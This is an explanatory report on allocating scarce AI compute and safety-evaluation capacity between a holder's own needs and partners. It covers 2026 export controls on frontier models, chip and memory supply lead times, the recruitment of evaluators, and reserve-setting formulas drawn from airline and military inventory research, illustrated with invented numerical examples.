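# Allocating scarce AI compute and safety-evaluation capacity between own needs and partners

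## What is being allocated, and who decides

Training and running an AI model takes large numbers of specialised chips, and judging whether the model is safe takes specialists who know how to attack it. A few governments and companies have much of both. Their allies, customers and foreign counterparts want a share, so they must decide how much to keep for themselves and whose requests to meet first. The same questions arise over access to frontier models, the most capable current AI systems, because every answer from such a model uses some of its owner's chip time.

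The holder has a fixed amount of capacity this month and must decide on a partner's request without knowing how much it will need for itself next month. Mistakes are slow to repair because new chips and evaluators take months or years to arrive. Requests also tend to go in one direction, from those with little capacity to those with more. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

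Few governments publish a policy on lending compute or safety-evaluation capacity. The public record consists of some rules in force, a larger number of decisions that officials or reporters have described, and proposals. It contains hardly any numerical examples, so the arithmetic below uses an invented case.

### The three resources

A small laboratory has 1,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work), 20 people who test models, and a secret test of 200 tasks. In an ordinary month it uses 400 GPUs to answer customers' requests and 300 to train its next model, leaving 300 spare. The AI institute of an allied country asks for 200 GPUs for three months, early access to the newest model, help from four testers, and the secret test. The institute is a *partner*, which here means any outside body that makes such a request, whether a government, a company or a research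 institute. *Lending* means letting a partner use capacity for a time while the holder still owns it.

*Compute* means the chips, data centres, electricity and staff used to train or run models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that an owner can count hardware and shut a user out of it, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Those properties make compute convenient to lend. The partner can log in from abroad, or the laboratory can reserve hours for the partner's jobs, without moving any chips.

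The usual unit is the GPU-hour, one chip running for one hour. A month has about 730 hours (365 × 24 / 12), and CME Group sets the size of its compute futures contract at 730 GPU-hours, according to its *The new currency for the AI economy*. The institute's request for 200 chips for three months therefore comes to 200 × 730 × 3 = 438,000 GPU-hours. That is a maximum, because chips sometimes fail or sit idle. GPU-hours also differ in usefulness. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes the standard unit behind the futures as one hour of Nvidia's H100 chip at 16-bit precision, with preset coefficients for converting the hours of other chips.

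*Serving capacity* is the compute a laboratory has for answering requests to a finished model, here the 400 GPUs. Any number of people could in principle use the same trained model, but each answer takes chip time that no other user can have. The laboratory lends serving capacity by letting the partner send requests, perhaps at a guaranteed rate or ahead of other customers, while keeping the model on its own machines.

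*Evaluation capacity* is the people, tests, tools, model access and compute needed to measure what an AI system can do and how safe it is. It includes the *red team*, people who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses, and *held-out tests*, which their authors keep secret so that nobody can train a model on them. A holder lends this capacity by seconding staff, reserving testing hours or sharing tests.

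Before the US laboratory Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own teams attacked the model's safeguards "for thousands of hours in total", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). At 160 hours each, the 20 testers in the example work about 3,200 hours a month, so one release on that scale could occupy the whole team for weeks.

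### What comes back after a loan

The laboratory gets its GPUs back after three months, but it can't recover the 438,000 GPU-hours. *Two-Sided Market Design for Goods with Perishable Utility* (2025), a theoretical paper on compute markets, assumes that "idle compute capacity perishes if unused". The paper treats this as a simplification about sellers who have no other outlet, but it remains true that nobody can save an hour in March and run it in May. If the laboratory leaves its 300 spare GPUs idle, it loses 219,000 GPU-hours every month, which is the basic argument for lending them.

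A holder can store only finished work. If the laboratory runs June's training jobs in May on spare chips, it frees chips in June. This helps only with jobs it can foresee, not with emergencies. Futures would not supply the missing chips either, because CME Group's contracts settle in cash. A laboratory that bought them would receive money when rental prices rose, but would still have to find the chips.

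Seconded testers also return, but the laboratory loses their work for the months they are away. A held-out test may lose its value for good once it is shared, because it depends on secrecy. Once a developer trains on the tasks, a high score may show only that the model has seen the answers, and the laboratory has to write new tasks.

A tester can expose tasks just by running them on another company's model, because this normally means sending them to that company's servers, and companies keep records. Anthropic, for instance, requires customer data to be kept for 30 days with Fable 5 so that it can investigate attacks on the safeguards. Keeping the tasks is different from training on them, but after such a run their secrecy depends on the developer as well as the tester. Use can therefore run down the supply of held-out tests, whereas GPU-hours and staff time renew each month. If the institute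 exposes 50 of the 200 tasks, the laboratory can fully trust only the other 150 from then on.

### Recall, reserves and readiness

How much a loan hurts the holder depends on how quickly it can replace or recover the capacity it lent. *Replacement lead time* runs from the decision to replace capacity to the day the replacement is in use. *Recall time* is how long the holder needs to get lent capacity back, and it varies widely. Anthropic received a government order at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026 and announced the same day that it was cutting off every user's access to its two newest models. At the other extreme, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in January 2026 that the company had sold the GPUs covered by some of its largest customers' contracts for the hardware's entire useful life.

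Suppose the laboratory in the example finishes a new model and must test it for dangerous abilities within 20 days. The job takes 120,000 GPU-hours. For simplicity, assume the laboratory can spread it evenly over however many chips are free. *Readiness* is the ability to do an assigned task, such as this one, at the required scale within the required time.

| Terms of the loan | GPUs free for the test | Days to finish |
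|---|---|---|
| No loan | 300 | 17 |
| 200 GPUs lent, no right of recall | 100 | 50 |
| 200 GPUs lent, recall time of 14 days | 100, then 300 | 26 |
| 200 GPUs lent, immediate interruption allowed | 300 | 17 |

The laboratory misses its deadline by six days even with the two-week recall clause. With 250 GPUs it would finish in exactly 20 days. Those 250 GPUs are the *reserve* it needs, the capacity a holder keeps available for its own urgent work, and it could lend the remaining 50 on any terms. Real holders do not know beforehand how large the urgent job will be, so they have to set the reserve based on probabilities.

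*Preemption* means interrupting a lower-priority user to free capacity for a higher-priority one. If the laboratory could preempt immediately, it could lend all 300 spare GPUs and still have them back when it needed them. The partner would bear any loss from the interruption. *Two-Sided Market Design for Goods with Perishable Utility* assumes that a training run has no value to its user if it stops before its first usable checkpoint, a saved intermediate state of the model. Preemption also requires a *priority rule*, which determines whose request comes first when the holder cannot meet them all. Here the order might be urgent safety tests, then customers, then the institute.

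### Who decides

Sastry and colleagues count decision-makers at AI companies among the "policymakers" for compute, alongside legislators and security officials, and the division of control supports this classification.

Cloud firms decide how many of their chips outside customers may rent. In the same January call, Hood said Microsoft first supplies its own products, such as the Copilot assistant, then research and development, and gives the remainder to customers of Azure, its cloud service. She said Azure would have grown by more than 40%, rather than the reported 39%, if it had received every GPU that came online in the previous two quarters. Hood was describing a practice, which Microsoft can change at will. In Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), from October, chief executive Satya Nadella spoke more loosely of "one pool" that the company allocates by watching demand,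 which still exceeded supply.

Laboratories decide who may use their finished models, direct their own red teams, and ration compute internally. According to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, the AI researcher Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back, told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and left for OpenAI soon afterwards.

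National AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, control evaluators and tests but depend on the laboratories for access to unreleased models. Defence and intelligence agencies are both claimants and gatekeepers. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency has taken a key role in the US government's voluntary model-testing programme. Agencies also make policy through purchasing. In *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (Axios, 2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman says that "regulating by contract" gives great power to whichever agency negotiates the contract.

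Export authorities can override the other decision-makers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. It covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a closely related model with fewer guardrails and a strong ability to find software flaws. According to a law firm's analysis, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement applied to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. On its face, it would also have covered a foreign institute's evaluators. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers.

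Few officials outside Commerce had a formal say. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export bureau, told Congress that such letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). He said that assessing the models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce. The department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the Mythos 5 requirement on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later.

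It is unclear whether the law supports such an order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and receives a reply. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, and that a bill pending in Congress would grant the power the letter assumed already existed. The answer matters well beyond Anthropic, because holders usually lend by giving remote access.

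A government request can have much the same effect as an order. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before release and help it identify trusted partners for early access. When a congressman asked what would make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the White House's request. It objected that this should not become "the long-term default", according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

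By July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) was describing the administration as dictating which companies got new models. A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves or rejects releases, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. The denial is consistent with the text of the June order, which compels nobody, but a laboratory that had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight may still have felt pressure to do what the government wanted.

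### Scarcity, security and bargaining

A refusal is due to scarcity when the holder cannot spare the capacity. This is fairly common. According to the consultancy SemiAnalysis, cited in the Hindustan Times article on the hunt for computing power, the hourly price of H100 chips on one-year contracts rose 60% in a year. The objection would disappear if the holder had more chips or the partner were willing to accept preemption.

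A refusal on security grounds is based on what the partner, or someone who gains access through the partner, might do with the capacity, so adding chips would not change it. The Straits Times opinion piece *AI has granted America vast new powers* draws a parallel with fighter jets, where the United States kept the F-22 for itself and let allies have the F-35.

Bargaining is the reason for withholding access when the holder has capacity to spare and no particular fear of the partner, but wants something in return. The evidence for this motive is weaker. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, calls the American restrictions on model access "part of a broader transactional approach to alliances". It also quotes a European Commission spokesperson who, when discussing a planned technology dialogue with Washington, insisted that EU legislation "is not up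 for negotiation". Neither the reporter's characterisation nor the spokesperson's defensive remark establishes that Washington withheld a model to win a concession.

Conditions alone do not prove bargaining. Commerce lifted its controls after Anthropic promised to look for security risks in the models and report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Those promises address a security concern, which a demand for cheaper access or a trade concession would not have done.

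Officials often give several reasons at once. In the spring 2026 dispute over Mythos, the White House cited both security and a shortage of compute, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, and Anthropic replied that compute was "not a constraint". A partner can learn more about the reasons for a refusal by changing its offer. In the example, the institute could ask for idle GPU-hours only and accept immediate preemption. If the laboratory still refuses, scarcity of chips is not the whole explanation. If it agrees once the institute offers vetted staff and a secure site, the worry was security. If it agrees only when the institute promises to buy its products, it was bargaining. The method works less well for the secret test, because a leak would both breach security and use up the test.

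## How long it takes to replace compute and evaluators

The laboratory in the example could lend 200 GPUs without much worry if it could buy 200 more within a week, but in 2026 it would have to queue. An AI chip passes through several factories before anyone can install it, and the building that receives it needs a large electricity supply, cooling and, for secret work, government approval. Evaluators are also slow to replace, because the holder has to find people with rare skills, obtain security clearances for some of them, and give them tests that the newest models can't already pass.

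### From the chip factory to the data centre

Most of the chip figures with dates come from *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (May 2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS argues that chips have overtaken electricity as the tightest limit on new AI data centres. It draws on rental prices, company accounts, analysts' estimates of factory output, and public statements by executives between October 2025 and April 2026.

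The statements are the weakest part of this evidence. Chip sellers benefit when people believe chips are scarce, and AI companies can blame slow growth on supply. Orders can mislead too. According to CNAS, buyers in the shortage that followed the pandemic ordered the same parts twice to be sure of getting them, and manufacturers expanded to meet demand that turned out not to exist. Rental prices are better evidence because customers pay them. Chips usually get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, but the H100, which dates from 2023, cost more to rent in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier.

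Fabrication, the first step, is slow to expand. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, takes two to four years to build a factory, and sometimes longer. Much of that time goes into the clean rooms, which are needed because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which make the most advanced current AI chips, ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025. Since late 2025 they have run near or above 100%, partly because TSMC has postponed maintenance. Customers have booked its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028, as well as all the output of a fourth Arizona factory that TSMC has not started building. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027.

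A buyer can avoid waiting for a new factory, though, if it gets a place on an existing line, and a company can sometimes reassign those places quickly. When uncertainty over regulation stalled sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity to its next generation, Vera Rubin. Total output takes two to four years to grow, but one buyer's wait depends mostly on which other buyers it can displace. AI companies used to outbid smartphone makers for production slots. CNAS says this is becoming harder because the output of AI compute is more than tripling each year and approaching the total capacity of some lines. TSMC also holds capacity for customers with long records of steady demand, such as Apple, even at lower prices. Long-term contracts cover much of the rest, and a buyer can't always get around them by paying more.

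The next step is packaging, in which a factory joins the computing parts of a chip and its memory on a single base. Packaging was the main limit on AI chip supply in 2023. TSMC has since expanded, and CNAS cites SemiAnalysis's description of packaging as "tight but easing", without giving a lead time in months. Packaging can still delay a large buyer. Analysts reportedly cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because of limited packaging capacity.

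High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor, may stay scarce the longest. Only three large manufacturers are left, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and they cut investment in 2023 and 2024 while they were losing money. New factories will take years. High-bandwidth memory also takes three to four times as many silicon wafers per gigabyte as standard memory, so making more of it leaves less memory for ordinary computers. Some memory prices rose by more than 600% in 2025. SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could continue until 2030.

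Executives disagree about which of these steps limits chip supply. In January 2026 Wei said it was TSMC's supply of finished wafers. In March Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said it was memory. Both could be right, since a chip needs both and each company has its own contracts. If Wei's forecast for 2027 and SK Hynix's for 2030 both hold, memory will limit supply after wafers no longer do.

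The memory shortage has spread to servers. Meta is keeping some older data centres running longer than planned because, it said, buying new servers "cannot keep pace with demand growth in the near term". Electricity was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025, and Microsoft still called energy its main concern in late 2025. Companies that expect to be short of power also order fewer chips, which gives chip manufacturers less reason to expand. CNAS gives no lead times for servers, grid connections or cooling, but the US intelligence agencies' recent trouble shows how the later steps can delay a buyer.

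### The intelligence agencies' shortage

In May 2026 The New York Times reported that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to buy advanced chips for American spy agencies, and that the administration was also moving $800 million from other uses to buy computing capacity faster. The article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), relies largely on unnamed current and former officials, and the White House declined to discuss the shortage.

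The agencies wanted data centres that could run Grace Blackwell, an Nvidia chip that needs a lot of electricity and specialised liquid cooling, but they had not budgeted enough in earlier years to build them. They run their classified AI models mainly on Amazon Web Services networks, in data centres that are physically separate from the commercial ones and follow stricter security rules, so Amazon can't simply give them part of an ordinary data centre. The newspaper reported that even if Congress had approved the money immediately, the agencies would have faced a significant delay while Amazon and other providers built suitable sites.

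Some invented figures show why. Suppose chips arrive nine months after the order, while builders need 18 months to finish a site with enough power and cooling. Installation then takes one month and security accreditation, the official approval to handle secret material, another four. The chip order and the construction run side by side, so only the longer of the two counts:

max(9, 18) + 1 + 4 = 23 months

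Extra spending shortens the wait only if it speeds up the step that is delaying the rest. If the agency pays extra to get the chips in three months, it still waits 23 months. If the builders finish in 12 months, the wait falls to 17 months.

The Pentagon plans to build data centres and buy the first GPUs for them at the same time. Its budget request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, includes $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The data centres would be spread across several sites and accredited for highly sensitive intelligence. This approach is faster than finishing the buildings first, but a construction delay could leave expensive chips in storage. When DefenseScoop asked about the timeline, an official said the infrastructure would be essential but did not give one.

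Meanwhile, the agencies found partial ways around the shortage. Anthropic's Mythos model, released in April, runs best on the new chips but also works on the previous generation. The White House chief of staff let the National Security Agency keep using an advanced Anthropic model, although the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain threat. Agencies could also do some work on unclassified networks, at the risk of exposing secrets. Even with the right chips, the National Security Agency would have needed a separate agreement with OpenAI, because the company's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the agency.

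Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Congress has approved the $9 billion, because the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) puts the amounts for individual programmes in a classified annex. The sum is large for the agencies, at about 11.5% of the $78.1 billion that Congress gave the National Intelligence Program for fiscal 2026, a total reported in ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*.

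The House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would significantly increase funding for access to frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. But an authorisation act only permits spending, and a separate appropriations act has to supply the money. The Senate's version of the appropriations act, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. It was still a committee draft on 15 November. If the $9 billion depends on that bill, the agencies had by then waited almost six months since the newspaper report for money that would only start the building work.

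The administration also asked for emergency money in June, mostly for the war with Iran. The request included $12.1 billion for "other classified programs", according to AP's *White House seeks $87.6B from Congress for Iran war costs* (2026). No public evidence connects this money to a secret chip purchase, though one could easily be hidden there. Forecast International could not determine how much of the classified money was even related to the war (*Iran War Supplemental Deepens FY27 Budget Uncertainty*, 2026).

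The Pentagon's own AI money looks less secure. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the administration sought $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. House appropriators called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated". In November Mike Rogers, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", as reported in Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Senate appropriators had moved nearly $69 billion of the requested money into the ordinary budget, prioritising missile defence, drones and munitions.

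Building data centres on military bases may involve another step, because the House defence spending bill would require scrutiny of such proposals, according to Picon (2026), in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*.

### Replacing evaluators and their tests

Because the chip shortage left them without Grace Blackwell chips, the CIA, the National Security Agency and others on classified networks struggled to test the newest versions of ChatGPT as well as to use them. Adding testers would not have solved this, because they would have had no suitable machines to run the model on.

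A holder that lacks evaluators must first recruit them. A good evaluator understands how models work and how to attack them, and often needs expert knowledge of a field such as biology or network security. Public institutes compete for these people with the laboratories whose models they test. Recruits who will handle classified material then need a security clearance before they can start that part of the job. After that, experienced testers have to train them, which temporarily reduces the team's output. These stages mostly happen in sequence, so a delay in any of them means the new tester becomes useful later.

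An agency can also start with people who already have clearances and teach them about AI. The Senate's intelligence bill would create a fellowship that sends intelligence employees to technology companies to gain experience and then brings them back. This avoids the wait for clearance, but the agency does without them while they are away.

New evaluators also need new tests. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, times skilled people on its tasks and then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This requires tasks that the model sometimes fails. METR's suite contains 228 tasks, but only five take a person 16 hours or longer. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

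Five tasks give little evidence of how well a model handles long tasks. A model with a 50% chance of completing any task of that length, trying each of the five once, would complete four or five of them 19% of the time (6/32). A much stronger model, with an 80% chance on each, would complete three or fewer 26% of the time. An evaluator who saw one model score four and another score three could not be confident which was better. Repeated attempts would measure the models' performance on those five tasks more precisely, but not on long tasks in general.

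Longer replacement tasks also need human baselines, the times that skilled people take to complete them. Suppose the laboratory in the example wants 50 new tasks of 40 hours each and has three people attempt every one. The attempts would take 50 × 40 × 3 = 6,000 hours, or 37.5 months of one person's work at 160 hours a month. The laboratory's 20 testers would need almost two months. People who wrote a task could not be timed on it because they would know the solution, so the laboratory would probably hire outsiders. A larger group could finish sooner, but each attempt would still take a full working week, and people who gave up would use paid hours without producing a completion time.

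Evaluators also need somewhere safe to run the tests. To find out whether a model can break into a company's network, they have to build an imitation network realistic enough to be informative and isolated enough that the model can't reach real targets. They must check that each task is solvable and that the scoring can't be tricked. If the test contains classified information, they also need accredited premises and suitable chips, which are scarce and which the agency's other AI work also requires.

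### Why replacements can arrive out of date

Nvidia typically releases a new chip every year, so a data centre that takes 23 months to complete may open one or two generations behind. A factory that takes two to four years spans two to four generations. The agencies' existing facilities show the risk of planning for the wrong generation. They could run older chips but could not power or cool the hardware that some new models required.

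An older chip may still be worth having. Mythos worked on the previous generation, and the rise in H100 rents shows that customers still find uses for a chip from 2023. But a particular model may not run on old hardware. A holder that lends GPUs and orders replacements therefore needs to consider both whether the number matches what it lent and whether the new chips will run the models it expects to be using when they arrive.

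Models change faster than chips. Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026 and its successor, Mythos 5, in June. If the laboratory had started timing people on its 50 new tasks when Mythos came out, it would have finished around when Mythos 5 came out, not counting the months spent writing the tasks. Test writers therefore need to include tasks that current models can't do. But if every task is too hard, all current models score zero and the test can't distinguish between them. Test writers need a stock of tasks across a range of difficulty, and they need to add harder ones before models can do the hardest existing ones.

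Testers' skills go out of date more slowly, since someone who has learned to attack one model can apply much of that knowledge to the next. Testers are also hard to replace, because new recruits lack that experience.

In the table, "not researched" leaves open whether a figure exists.

| Resource | Replacement lead time | Recall time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip fabrication | 2–4 years for a new factory, sometimes longer; 2-nanometre lines full through 2028 | Not applicable | CNAS |
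| Packaging | No figure in months; "tight but easing" | Not applicable | CNAS |
| High-bandwidth memory | Years for new factories; shortage possible until 2030 | Not applicable | CNAS |
| Servers, power connection, cooling | Not researched | Not applicable | None |
| Security accreditation | Not researched | Not applicable | None |
| Classified data centre for the newest chips | "Significant delay" even with immediate funding; no figure in months | Not researched | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
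| Lent GPUs | Depends on the buyer's place in the queue | Set by contract; at the longest, the chips' whole useful life | Microsoft, for recall |
| Serving capacity | As for GPUs | Same day, if the holder can cut off access | Anthropic, for recall |
| Recruited and cleared evaluators | Not researched | Not researched | None |
| Long tests with human baselines | Almost 2 months for timing alone, in the invented case | Secrecy may be impossible to recover after exposure | Illustrative arithmetic |
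| Secure test environment | Not researched | Not researched | None |

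## How much to hold back

A holder has to set its reserve before it knows how much it will need. Army depots have the same problem with spare parts, and airlines with seats. Researchers worked out formulas for both problems decades ago, and these also suit compute and safety tests, provided the holder can forecast its own demand reasonably well.

### Capacity that comes back

Suppose a laboratory owns C GPUs and lends L of them. If its own needs rise, it has to manage with the other C − L until it gets the lent chips back or installs new ones. The waiting time, T, is the shorter of the recall time and the replacement lead time. The queue for new chips is now so long that replacement is seldom faster, so T is usually the recall time in the loan agreement.

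The laboratory needs to know its peak demand during T, meaning the largest number of GPUs it will need at any one moment. An average would mislead it, because a laboratory with enough chips for the month as a whole can still run short in the week of an emergency. It runs short if peak demand exceeds C − L. Since it can't rule that out entirely, it picks a risk it will accept, say 5%, and finds the number of GPUs that peak demand has a 95% chance of staying below. If Q is that number, the 95th percentile of peak demand, then the largest safe loan is

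L = C − Q

The following figures are illustrative. A laboratory has 10,000 GPUs and can recall any loan within a month. Its peak demand over a month follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 6,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000. In a normal distribution, 5% of outcomes lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so

Q = 6,000 + 1.645 × 1,000 = 7,645

L = 10,000 − 7,645 = 2,355

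Now suppose the laboratory can neither recall the loan nor replace the chips for a year. The peak over a year is harder to forecast than the peak in a single month, and it will normally be higher, because more can go wrong in twelve months and the laboratory may grow. If the yearly peak has a mean of 7,500 and a standard deviation of 1,500, Q is about 9,968, and the laboratory can safely lend 32 GPUs.

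In this example, the recall clause lets the laboratory lend more than 2,300 extra GPUs. A partner who wants a large loan may therefore do better by promising to return the GPUs quickly than by offering a higher price.

The 5% risk applies to each month separately. If the laboratory keeps 2,355 GPUs on loan all year, and one month's peak is independent of the next, it has a 46% chance of running short at least once (1 − 0.95¹²). To bring the risk for the whole year down to 5%, it could lend only about 1,370 GPUs. The recall clause would still limit each shortage to about a month.

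### Counting the partner's use

The percentile formula does not account for how the partner would use the chips. A laboratory that followed it strictly would refuse the 2,356th GPU to an ally testing a dangerous model just as it would to a company generating advertisements.

In the early 1970s some airlines began selling cheap seats to people who booked well ahead. BOAC, now British Airways, required at least 21 days. Each cheap seat sold might displace a passenger who would have paid full fare later, and each seat held back might fly empty, so airlines had to compare the two uses from the start. Ken Littlewood, who worked at BOAC, proposed a rule in his 1972 paper *Forecasting and control of passenger bookings* (reprinted in a journal in 2005). As McGill and van Ryzin explain it in their 1999 survey, *Revenue Management*, an airline should accept discount bookings as long as they bring in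 more than it can expect from future full-fare bookings for the same seats.

For compute, the holder should keep the next GPU for itself as long as

value in own use × chance of needing it > value to the partner

If the partner's use is worth a fifth as much as the holder's, the holder keeps protecting GPUs until the chance of needing the next one falls to 20%. In a normal distribution, that point is 0.842 standard deviations above the mean. With one-month recall, the laboratory protects 6,000 + 0.842 × 1,000 = 6,842 GPUs and can lend 3,158.

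Comparing individual GPUs shows why. Suppose the partner's use of a GPU is worth 1 and the laboratory's is worth 5. The laboratory has about a 50% chance of needing its 6,000th GPU, so keeping it is worth 2.5 on average. That is more than the partner's 1, so the laboratory should not lend it. The laboratory has only a 5% chance of needing its 7,645th GPU, so keeping that one is worth 0.25 on average, and the partner should have it.

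| Time before the chips return | Keep, at 5% risk | Lend, at 5% risk | Keep, by Littlewood's rule | Lend, by Littlewood's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 7,645 | 2,355 | 6,842 | 3,158 |
| One year | 9,968 | 32 | 8,762 | 1,238 |

The percentile formula limits how often the holder runs short, however much the partner loses as a result. Littlewood's rule maximises the chips' expected total value to both parties. This allows a shortage in one month out of five, because the partner gets so much use from the loan in the other four. When the laboratory runs short, it lacks about 560 GPUs on average under Littlewood's rule, compared with about 420 under the percentile formula's 5% limit.

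The two calculations agree when the partner's use is worth 5% of the holder's. Someone who insists on a 5% limit is therefore implicitly treating the holder's use as 20 times as valuable as the partner's. That may be fair if the holder needs the chips to check whether a model can help someone build a weapon, but it is harder to defend if the chips would only make a chatbot answer faster.

Littlewood's rule has problems too. An airline can compare two fares in pounds, but an ally's safety test has no market price, and the holder, who sets both values, may be tempted to underrate the partner's. The holder might also need a GPU only for the few days of its peak, while the partner would have used it all month, so the fair comparison is between the value of those few days and the value of the whole loan.

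Littlewood's rule also maximises an average. McGill and van Ryzin argue that this suits airlines because they make millions of booking decisions a year, so the good and bad outcomes even out. But a laboratory makes only a handful of large loans, and a government may face one serious emergency in a decade. The rule suits routine work, where a shortage means delay. Where a single shortage could do lasting damage, the holder has good reason to use a percentile instead and set the accepted risk well below 5%.

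### What army depots found

Military and industrial suppliers studied the same choice before the airlines did. Veinott's *Optimal Policy in a Dynamic, Single Product, Nonstationary Inventory Model* (1965) examines how much to stock when several classes of customer draw on the same product. Topkis's *Optimal Ordering and Rationing Policies in a Nonstationary Dynamic Inventory Model* (1968) then works out when a supplier should ration by critical levels. Each class of customer has its own level, and the supplier serves that class only if no more important customer is waiting and the stock stays above the level. A later paper, *A model for use in the rationing of inventory during lead time*, works like the 5% limit. The manager chooses how reliably to meet urgent demand and calculates the reserve from that.

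Kaplan (1968), an analyst for the US Army, studied what depots should do with scarce parts while they wait for a delivery. He proposed a reserve level below which a depot stops filling routine orders and keeps the rest for urgent ones. If urgent orders arrive at a steady, known rate, the best level is

D × (W − 1) / W

where D is the urgent demand expected before the delivery and W is how many times worse it is to delay an urgent order than a routine one. With D = 100 parts and W = 5, the depot keeps 80. It may seem odd to keep only 80 parts when it knows it will get urgent orders for 100. But the last 20 orders will arrive shortly before the delivery and won't wait long, whereas a routine customer who receives a part today avoids the whole wait.

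Kaplan tested several policies in a simulation that used real orders for 235 aviation items. He measured the average value of unfilled orders, weighting urgent ones more heavily. When he treated urgent orders as only twice as important, a reserve did little or no good. When he treated them as ten times as important and the delivery was 84 days away, a simple rule that reserved a fixed fraction of expected urgent demand cut the measure by 5.3%, and a mathematically optimised rule cut it by 6.6%.

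Improving the forecasts helped more than optimising the rule. The average error in Kaplan's quarterly forecasts was close to 100%. When he substituted very good forecasts, the simple rule cut the measure by 11.7% and the optimised one by 14%. He recommended a simple rule and published the work in a journal as *Stock Rationing* (1969). *A Threshold Inventory Rationing Policy for Service-Differentiated Demand Classes* (2003), which grew out of a study of US military spare parts, also found that a single fixed threshold performed nearly as well as the best possible policy. A laboratory would probably gain more from improving its record of urgent requests than from refining its formula.

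Kaplan's reserve shrinks as the delivery gets closer, because less time remains for urgent orders to arrive. He advised depots never to turn away a routine order because of a reserve level more than two weeks old. A laboratory waiting for new chips could lend a little more each week, as long as it trusts the delivery date.

He also saw a danger that his simulation left out. A customer whose routine order goes unfilled may run out and come back with an urgent one. Similarly, if a laboratory refuses a foreign institute chips for routine testing, the institute may miss a fault in a model and return months later needing far more help.

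### Tests that do not come back

Because held-out tests get used up, the holder has to know how low the stock can fall before it starts making more. That level is the *reorder point*:

reorder point = mean use over the lead time + safety margin

The safety margin exists because use varies. *Optimal Inventory Policy*, by Arrow, Harris and Marschak, starts with a stock whose future use is constant and known, then turns to uncertain demand, which evaluators usually face.

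In another invented case, an institute uses up an average of 20 held-out items a month, with a standard deviation of 5, and needs nine months to write and check replacements. It expects to use 9 × 20 = 180 items in that time. If each month's use is independent of the others, busy and quiet months partly cancel out, and the standard deviation over nine months is 5 × √9 = 15. For a 5% risk of running out, the safety margin is 1.645 × 15, or about 25, so the institute should start writing replacements when it has about 205 items left.

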